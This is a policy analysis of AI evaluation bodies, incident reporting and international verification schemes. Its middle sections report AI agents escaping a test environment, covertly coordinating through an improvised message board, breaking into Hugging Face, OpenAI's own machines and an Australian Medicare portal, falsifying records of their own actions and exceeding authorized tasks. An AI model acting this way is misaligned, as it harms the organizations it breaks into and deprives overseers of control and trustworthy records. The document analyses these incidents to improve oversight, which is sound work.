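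A statute would make it harder for an administration to sideline CAISI. Without one, officials can change a lot by instruction. In June, they stopped it from publishing its assessments, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that President Trump ordered agencies in September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

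CAISI says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That is a respectable number for a small office, but the count doesn't measure how thorough the tests were. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The British testers may have found more, or CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

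The Fable episode shows more clearly that CAISI lacks formal influence over government decisions. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the government forced the model offline, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on that decision. No law required the officials to consider CAISI's results, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more influence within its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In December 2025, it published a report that drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. This gives it a stronger public record than CAISI, though its evaluations still depend on developers' willingness to provide their models.

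The EU AI Office has the powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the office's staff of more than 125 also work on research, innovation and the rest of the Act, which leaves far fewer people to test frontier models. The power to fine is too new for anyone to know how well the office can use it. The best evidence will be the first evaluations it completes, especially any whose results a company disputes.

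### When the evaluator runs out of time

OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer proceed without waiting for CAISI once the evaluation deadline has passed, so Khan concludes that the evaluation requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with its evaluations. Because CAISI could only advise, she compares the arrangement to a well-funded government "red team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) combined with a duty to disclose the findings.

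Khan thinks this would work for most of the blueprint, since bad publicity and the threat of liability give companies a reason to fix problems. It is weakest for catastrophes, because compensation can't undo an engineered pandemic. She also sees a legitimate reason for the design, since it keeps a single government office from deciding what a company may release.

Suppose that developers release 24 frontier models a year and that each evaluation takes one team six weeks, for a total of 144 team-weeks of work. An evaluator with three teams, each working 48 weeks a year, could keep up on average, but it would have no spare capacity and could quickly fall behind.

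But developers don't space their releases evenly. In September 2026 they released about seven models. If seven models arrive together and the institute must finish each within 30 days, it has to do 42 team-weeks of work in about 4.3 weeks, so it needs about ten teams.

| Illustrative case | Work in team-weeks | Time available | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 releases spread over a year | 144 | 48 working weeks | 3 |
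| 7 releases spread evenly over a month, 30 days for each | 42 | About 8 weeks from first arrival to last deadline | 6 |
| 7 releases on the same day, 30 days for each | 42 | About 4.3 weeks | About 10 |

With three teams, the institute could finish only two of the seven evaluations in time, and the other five models could go on sale untested. If it instead divided its time equally, each model would get less than two team-weeks, under a third of what a proper test takes. That might be worse, because all seven reports would arrive on time and the public would not know how shallow the tests had been. A developer that expected a bad result would also have a reason to release its model in a busy month.

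The calculation assumes that teams can split the work of an evaluation, since one team alone would need six weeks. Some experiments don't go faster with more people, and a cybersecurity team can't take over a biology test, so even ten teams may be too few. Yet ten permanent teams would spend only about 30% of their time on these evaluations. They could use the rest to retest released models and improve their methods, but a government looking for savings might well see them as idle.

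The time-limited extension that Khan prefers would help only partly. In the illustrative case, an extra 30 days would let three teams finish four evaluations instead of two, which still leaves three models untested. They would need 14 weeks to finish all seven. An extension that long would protect the public better, but it would delay developers because the government failed to hire enough testers.

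Hiring these experts is difficult even with a large budget. Khan expects that, on a budget of $100 million a year, computing power would be less of a constraint than the cost of experts and of secure facilities for classified work. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology official, told Congress in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to serve temporary "tours of duty". Special hiring powers could bring them in faster but would not close the pay gap. Khan also warns that people who move between AI companies and their evaluator need strict rules on conflicts of interest. CAISI would also need security clearances for its staff and channels for receiving secret data from other agencies.

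OpenAI accepts that CAISI must be ready before the evaluations become compulsory, but its blueprint doesn't define "ready". A plan could define it as passing a rehearsal. For example, compulsory testing might begin once the institute had evaluated seven models in one month and outside reviewers had found the work was done properly.

### Readiness in 24 countries

If a plan relies on many governments, an assessor has to check the capacity of each. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 assessment of 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, is a starting point. It covers six dimensions: institutions, safety testing, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. These contain 22 indicators, based on 130 yes-or-no questions that researchers answered from public information.

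For each indicator, a country receives one of five tiers: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Every tier except D has conditions, and a country gets the highest tier it qualifies for. The World Internet Conference describes countries in tiers S and A as having "relatively stable arrangements". For example, tier A for incident reporting requires an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record that officials have handled actual incidents since 2024. A country with the channel and the duty but no such record gets a B.

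| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Resources and implementation | 7 |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | 6 |
| Control over deployment | 5 |

Governments probably do find it easier to write standards than to carry them out, as these figures suggest, but part of the difference between 16 and 6 comes from the scoring. A country can reach tier A on standards by adopting an international standard unchanged, joining the relevant international committee and publishing a work plan. Tier A on incident reporting is harder to reach because the country must have handled a real incident.

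The indicator for resources is also less demanding than it sounds. To reach tier A, a country needs a permanent body or post for AI governance, binding rules for the government's own use of AI, and one further item, which can be a training course for civil servants instead of a dedicated budget. Tier S requires dedicated funding, but not any particular amount. Even so, only seven countries reached tier A or higher, so a plan that assumes the others already have adequate resources is probably too optimistic.

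Public documents can prove that an institute exists, but they rarely show how many of its posts are filled, whether its testers are competent or whether a company gave them the model in time. They also omit secret work. The World Internet Conference counts published actions from January 2024 to August 2026, so it would count an American evaluation published in 2025, even though CAISI has since stopped publishing, but not one that CAISI completed privately in July. Countries also differ in how much they disclose, and a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence.

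Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the programme behind the assessment. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself, an international organization based in Beijing. Contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as foreign academics and non-profits. China is one of the countries assessed, and its government regulates some contributors' employers. These ties don't show that the results are biased, and others can repeat the work using the published criteria. But anyone who relies on a country's tier for an important decision should check the underlying evidence, and preferably ask the institute itself about its staff and access.

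### Ways to add capacity

When a body can't do its task alone, a plan can bring in private evaluators, share the work with other countries or charge developers for it.

*Accredited private evaluators* are most useful when many models arrive at once, because an institute can hire them for a busy month without employing ten teams all year. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license and oversee such firms. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

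The main difficulty is still the shortage of qualified firms, which Khan expects will take years to overcome. CAISI would also have to examine firms before licensing them, which might slow its own testing at first. A licence alone would not guarantee firms access either, since the Associated Press points out that AI companies can currently limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

*Shared testing between countries* keeps them from doing the same work twice. CAISI and UK AISI already have a memorandum on sharing research and model tests, and an international network of government testers has run joint exercises, including one on AI agents in 2025. If two institutes with five teams each could divide the seven models in the illustrative case, together they would have enough people.

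They would also have to trust each other's results. The World Internet Conference warns that the same model can get different verdicts under different benchmarks and risk categories. It recommends starting with common methods and joint tests, and only gradually moving towards accepting each other's conclusions. Some tests need classified information that a government won't share even with an ally. Cooperation also does little to reduce the workload in busy months, because a major model often launches in many countries at once, so their institutes all need to test it at the same time.

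*Fees on developers* could make funding grow with the number of models, whereas CAISI's regular budget has stayed the same for three years. If ten teams cost, say, $48 million a year, a fee of $2 million for each of 24 models would pay for them. A large developer could easily afford that, but a university or a start-up might not be able to.

Fees can also make an evaluator depend on the companies it evaluates. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration, and in exchange the agency works to agreed review deadlines. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before those deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data. AI companies would probably ask for deadlines too. A fee for each model would also bring in less money when companies delayed releases over safety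 concerns, which is when the evaluator might have the most to investigate. A yearly charge on each developer would provide steadier income, but the government would still have to offer salaries high enough to fill the posts.

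## Reporting failures and revising the plan

Even a fully staffed institute will miss some dangers, so a plan also needs a way to learn from failures. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of outside organizations while companies were training or testing the agents. The timelines of these incidents show how quickly anyone noticed, who told whom and what changed afterwards.

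### Repairs, procedures and assumptions

An organization can respond to a failure by repairing the fault, changing a threshold or procedure, or changing an assumption behind its plan. OpenAI did all three after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face in July.

On 5 July, before the attack, OpenAI's staff were responding to the failure of an internal software server that agents had overloaded. They removed exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the server. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the new server came online early on 6 July, but less than two days later agents used it to reach the internet again through another weakness they had found.

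Since the attack, OpenAI has been writing new rules on which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop the work. An employee who sees something odd should then know whom to tell, though the rules don't fix any vulnerability in the software.

OpenAI also had to give up the assumption that its test environment would contain the agents. It had relied on this when it ran internal tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It now intends to check how models behave throughout their development, including models that it will never release. The first stage of the invented plan makes a similar assumption, that everyone else is safe if only the company's own staff use the model. But the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only. The ministry should therefore require containment and monitoring from the start of training.

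Repairs are quick and embarrass nobody, so organizations tend to stop there. To guard against this, a plan can require that if a similar failure happens within a year of a repair, the owner reviews the procedure and an outsider reviews the assumption behind it.

### The steps from failure to revision

| Step | What should happen | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices that a model has done something it shouldn't | Nobody reads the logs, or the monitors look for the wrong behaviour |
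| Report | That person tells those who can act, inside and outside the company | The news stays with one team or lands in an unread inbox |
| Investigate independently | Outsiders establish what happened and why | The company chooses the dates, the records and the length of the visit |
| Publish | Others learn enough to protect themselves | The account comes late, omits the cause or changes without notice |
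| Revise | The owner changes the plan | The owner promises only to consider a change |
| Check the revision | Someone other than the owner tests whether the change works | Nobody looks again until the next incident |

When an early step breaks down, it hides any problems in the later ones. A company may have reported no incidents because it is safe or because it isn't looking for them.

Evaluators have failures too, and METR (2026) published an account of two of its own incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to a partner company's public models. METR revoked the access of the researcher involved, told the company and had a security consultant validate its findings. It also admitted it had no way to cap spending on the stolen key. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, so it could probably have kept quiet, but because it published the account, other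 evaluators can check whether their own keys have a spending limit.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the server fails | 6 before |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown party | 5 |
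| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of its agents' involvement and contacts Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | 10 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 14 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some other training | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 46 |

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled the July server failure did not know about the board or what the messages meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report had not reached them even within a single company. Metz and Stone note in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "could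 have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI then missed the attack itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of it only about a week later. The alert on 19 July came from a separate break-in, in which agents had gained control of some of OpenAI's own computers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face had by then told the police and the public about an attacker it could not identify. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later the two companies compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both. If Hugging Face had kept its intrusion secret, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

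Stopping the models also took time. OpenAI reported that the whole family of internal models had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

The outside investigation was unusual because no law required OpenAI to allow one. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both non-profits. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

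OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they stated that it had not, except where noted in the report. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the break-in at OpenAI and the company's planned remedies. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argues in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the break-in at OpenAI probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation terrifying.

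OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after they raised gaps in the data, for six days in all. Cotra says their view of the incident changed a lot over that time, and they didn't understand how the agents had organized themselves until the last day. If they had stopped after two days, they would have drawn confident conclusions from too little evidence. They also had to rely on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and Wijk found that it tended to accept the agents' justifications.

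METR had already published a list of what a full investigation would need. Outsiders should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They should also judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower early one to establish the basic facts.

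Public accounts of the attack changed as people learned more. OpenAI, for example, added that its agents had used accounts on four other services and that its Astra model was not involved. The August report qualified the statement about Astra, since a different model from the same family had taken part in the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that changing an account is not a failure if the correction is dated, but would be if the change were made silently.

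OpenAI's safety group and a committee of its board reviewed the remedies, but the outside investigators did not. The evidence on whether the remedies worked is mixed. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went beyond its authorized tasks, so the tendency probably persisted after the August changes, though this time OpenAI caught it before release.

### The Medicare portal and other late disclosures

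OpenAI took much longer to tell the Australian government about another break-in. On 18 June US time, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September Australian time. The gap was 83 days, based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which gives both dates in Australian time.

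OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in for the first 54 days. It found the break-in during a review, begun after the Hugging Face attack, of old training and test runs, and had documented it by 12 August. It did not tell the government for another 29 days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

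The government was slow too. OpenAI's email went to a public address for security tips, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Staff had rated the incident as low impact. That was reasonable for the data involved, since OpenAI had found no sign that the agent saw patient records, but less reasonable given what the agent had done on its own. A good reporting rule would have sent the notice to a staffed office that could assess both the risk to the data and the agent's behaviour.

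In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) treats compulsory reporting as settled, but the recommendation is only to "consider" it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals set no reporting rule or start date. The government also withheld the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations address the cause.

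Anthropic's first disclosure was about as late. On 30 July, it announced that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest of which took place in April, three to four months before. The only figure for Google is pooled with those of other companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for a study published in May, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. This total shows that the problem is not confined to one company, but it doesn't show how long any company waited to disclose its incidents.

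### What the reporting rules would have covered

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice come closest to covering these cases. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the RAISE Act was not yet in force when the cases occurred. Companies that sign the EU code accept its reporting deadlines as a way to meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
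|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour case |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
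| EU code | Serious harm to people, rights, property or critical infrastructure, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days by type of harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

If OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and the Medicare break-in on 12 August, the rules would have applied to the two incidents roughly as follows.

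| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, had it been in force | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack covered? | Arguably | Arguably | Probably |
| Report due | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
| Medicare break-in covered? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Report due if it were | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August |

The Hugging Face attack killed and injured nobody, so under SB 53 it could be reportable only as deception. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack materially raised catastrophic risk. The EU code fits better because it includes cyberattacks. But it applies most clearly to models on the European market, and the main model was never on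 sale. The duty to report would probably depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part.

The Medicare break-in falls outside all three rules on most readings, because it involved an unreleased model, little damage and no known deception of OpenAI. Anthropic's incidents would not count in California without an injury or deception. They might count in Europe, depending on how serious the breaches were and when Anthropic learned of them. New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which could include a model acting without a user's request if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That version would have fitted the events of 2026 better than the amended one.

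OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack before any of these deadlines, so the rules would not have sped up the disclosure. The deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident, and 9 of the 10 days before the disclosure passed before OpenAI discovered the attack. In the Medicare case, 54 of the 83 days passed before discovery. A company that seldom checks its logs can therefore meet the deadlines and still report an incident months after it happened.

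A plan should therefore set a deadline for reviewing agent activity as well as one for reporting incidents. If OpenAI had reviewed each week's activity within seven days and reported within 72 hours, Australia would have heard about the break-in by 29 June, provided that the reviewers recognized it. Regular reviews would be expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That review covers a huge backlog, though, so checking recent activity would presumably cost less per week.

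None of the three deadlines covers notifying the organization whose computers an agent has entered. That organization should be told first, because only it can fix the flaw. A report to an office in Sacramento, for example, would not have taken the Medicare portal offline.

### What aviation does

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

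The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 partly because of that crash. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and warns others of the danger. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

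The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the aviation regulator, investigates aviation accidents. It can demand evidence and takes control of the wreckage. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. American courts may not use its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages, so that the investigation stays separate from decisions about liability.

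Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to reporting, because engines, training and collision warnings also improved. NASA itself cautions that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs. In a 2016 study of American airlines, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that airlines learned from near misses that were obviously linked to past accidents, but tended to ignore others. In late May, OpenAI's team saw a warning that was similarly easy to ignore.

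Aviation also shows that collecting data is not enough if nobody acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 85 earlier, very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years, but nobody had made the necessary change.

AI lacks three things that make the aviation system work. The first is *protection for those who report*. SB 53 shields some employees from retaliation, but a company that voluntarily reports an incident gets little in return. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in without OpenAI's email, and OpenAI then faced calls for legal action. Australia may offer some protection from penalties to companies that report in time, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI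 safety standards and criminal penalties*. As in aviation, this protection should not cover a company that first hid the incident.

*Agreed definitions* are also missing. The World Internet Conference counts an event as an AI incident only if it has consequences such as injury, property loss or an infringement of rights, which excludes near misses. Khan notes that American officials still have no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident, four years after Congress passed a law requiring reports of them. A plan for AI could avoid some of this delay by listing examples. One could be an agent reaching the internet when the rules of its test prohibit it, which is easy to recognize and would have covered the events of 26 May.

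The last is *an investigator with access*. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong made the same comparison, and one wanted the law to require an investigation with the safety board's level of access after a severe incident. METR depends on good relations with the companies it investigates because, unlike an investigator with a legal right of entry, it has to be invited. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

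Some differences would remain even with all three. An aircraft can't rewrite its flight recorder, but agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, always on a small scale. Accident investigators often take a year or more, but companies replace models within months, so an AI investigator would need to issue a preliminary report within weeks and keep a copy of the model for later tests.

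### Blame, misuse and the cost of secrecy

Companies have a strong objection to publishing their failures voluntarily. The first to do so gets the bad press, while a rival that has looked less carefully seems safer. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, and a reader could easily conclude that it is the most dangerous developer when it may only have searched the hardest. The objection is much weaker if every company has to report. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome compulsory reporting, which makes sense because it has already been blamed for its failures.

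Publishing a detailed account of how agents broke into one company might also show criminals how to break into another. OpenAI dealt with this by telling the maker of its server software about the flaws and helping to test the repairs. A plan can likewise call for notifying the victim and the regulator immediately, publishing an early account of what happened, and releasing technical details only after the owners of the affected software have had time to repair it.

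Secrecy also leaves flaws open to other attackers. The Medicare portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI documented the break-in. Head Topics reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said AI has cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use by attackers to about ten hours. Even if the true figure is several times longer, waiting a month to understand the facts gave other attackers far too much time.

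It is also harder to make rules without a record of failures. Suhas Subramanyam, an American congressman, believes the July attack was unprecedented but says he can't be sure because reporting is still voluntary. The same uncertainty would affect the invented plan, under which a break-in at a real network is a reason to tighten safeguards. That rule can't work if the company finds the break-in two months later and then waits another month to report it.

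The ministry could make the gate work by requiring the company to review all agent activity, including activity during training, within a week. The company would then have 24 hours to tell the victim and the institute about any break-in, with whatever facts it had. The institute would choose the investigator, decide which records to examine, and publish a first account within 30 days. Six months later, someone who had no part in the changes would try to reproduce the failure.

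## Plans that depend on agreement between countries

The ministry in the invented plan can make a company open its logs or return a model to the trial. It has no such power over a company abroad, still less over a foreign government. No authority above states can run the gates in an agreement between them, so the agreement lasts only as long as each party prefers staying to leaving.

### What keeps a country in

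For an agreement between two rival countries not to train models above a certain level to hold, each country must expect to be better off inside it than outside, as it sees its own interests, and must be able to tell whether the other is cheating. Each must also know what will happen if the other withdraws, because a country that fears being left behind will prepare to leave first.

The more a country could gain by cheating, the more reliably inspectors must detect it. Suppose a country gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if it is caught, both compared with honest participation. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, a country can expect to benefit from cheating when (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *G* / (*G* + *L*). Inspectors therefore need a better than 50% chance of catching a cheat if the gain equals the loss, and better than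 99% if the gain is 99 times the loss. Superintelligence could offer a gain that large, so trade sanctions alone would probably not deter a government that expected to obtain it. Making cheating slow and unlikely to succeed is more promising, because it reduces the expected gain.

The other parties also have to discover a secret project and respond to it before it finishes. If the project takes two years, and discovery and response together take three, the response will come too late even if the inspectors correctly identify the project.

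### Four proposals

Haydn Belfield, who studies AI policy, proposes four institutions for frontier AI in a 2025 paper. The first is national regulation, which would require measures such as risk assessments, approval before large training runs and reports on how data centres are used. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonize and monitor these national regimes. Under a separate agreement, only countries with certified regimes could import the advanced chips that frontier models need, which would give countries a reason to join. This incentive is strong for countries that buy their chips abroad, but much weaker for China, which is building its own chip industry, and for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Finally, the United States would lead a partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI.

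ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) has three phases. In the first, *safety*, individual countries prohibit work on superintelligence and license other advanced AI, aiming to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, *stability*, an international system keeps rivalry between states from undoing those prohibitions. People develop much more powerful AI only in the third, *flourishing*, using a science that lets them predict and control it. One drawback of this order is that the first countries to impose the prohibitions would have to act before knowing whether their rivals would follow.

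Under the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. People could go on using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Much of the text deals with verification because the parties don't trust each other. An appendix describes how to build up to the full agreement in stages.

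The fourth proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It would allow AI to keep improving under joint supervision.

| Proposal | First step | Gate between stages | Owner | Verification | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | National rules for frontier models | Certified national rules before a country may import advanced chips | National regulators, then an international agency | The agency monitors national regimes | Frontier AI under common rules |
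| *A Narrow Path* | National prohibitions and licences | Prohibitions at home, then a stable international system | National regulators, then international bodies | Monitoring of computing power | Powerful AI that people can control |
| Draft treaty | A coalition led by the US and China | Training resumes only when it is safe | The coalition | Tracking of chips and checks on their use | A halt that can end |
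| Plan A | A US–China deal and a joint count of chips | A capability ceiling that both sides raise together | Each government, for its own companies | Audited data centres and published research | Superintelligence around 2040 |

All four plans leave the hardest judgment to the last gate, when somebody must decide whether it is safe to go further. They differ more on what should happen before then. Belfield would regulate frontier development, Plan A would slow it, and the other two would stop it.

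### Why inspectors would count chips

Software is easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, a great deal of electricity and a large building. Few companies design these chips and few factories can make them, so inspectors can start from the factories' production records, follow the sales to each owner and then visit the data centres to count the chips.

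A count of chips shows how much computing a country could do but not what it is doing. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit described a way to check what the chips are training. Each chip periodically saves a short fingerprint of the model it is training. The owner keeps a full record of the training run, and inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen pieces of it to see whether they get the same fingerprints. If the owner trained something other than what the record describes, the fingerprints won't match.

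Inspectors wouldn't need to repeat much of the work. If 1% of the work in a declared data centre belongs to a forbidden project, a single random check has a 99% chance of missing it, but 300 independent checks have only about a 5% chance of all missing it. If the forbidden share is 0.1%, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. These checks can't find work in a data centre that nobody has declared, so the count has to come first.

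The draft treaty's limits on training and on unmonitored chips work together. The full text from 2025 bars parties from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and it requires anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to put it under monitoring. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40% of that in practice. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would pass the training limit in about seven hours. Sixteen would need five years, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to break the limit in any useful time.

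That holds only while 10²⁴ operations are too few to produce a dangerous model. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and each discovery makes the 16 unmonitored chips more useful. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as hardware. Inspectors would find the research limits much harder to check than the number of chips, because researchers can share ideas in private conversation.

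Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that regulating AI chips would not require governments to monitor everybody's laptop, which is a common fear. The largest successful training run spread over separate locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it too used specialized AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which would be hard to keep secret. These figures are less reassuring about the laptops of 2040 than about those of 2026.

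### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the next president offers China a deal. Without it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. *Control new chips.* Both governments order the designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the factories to supply only licensed customers. Auditors from both countries check the shipments.
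2. *Find the existing ones.* Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records lead to most of the others. The team estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of them.
3. *Move them to declared data centres.* Each country's auditors inspect the other's sites and install devices that show what the chips are doing. Engineers would need another year or two to get these devices ready.
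4. *Raise the ceiling together.* From the early 2030s, existing companies train more capable models, but only up to a ceiling. Both countries raise it by the same amount at the same time, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.
5. *Pause in the mid-2030s.* The ceiling stops at the level of the best human experts. Those AIs then work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend.
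6. *Go further around 2040.* Once the parties are very confident in the result, they give aligned AIs the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after.

Alexander describes a pause with about ten years of research by expert-level AIs, but the dates in the scenario leave about five. The plan lets the parties extend the pause for as long as alignment remains unsolved, so 2040 is a guess at when it will be solved rather than a deadline.

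During the pause, the safeguards would have to work even if the AIs had bad intentions. The AIs would work in guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people, while separate teams kept trying to break the defences. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July 2026, so the plan needs far better containment than a leading company had then. The plan would stop at the expert level because such defences are not expected to hold a superintelligence.

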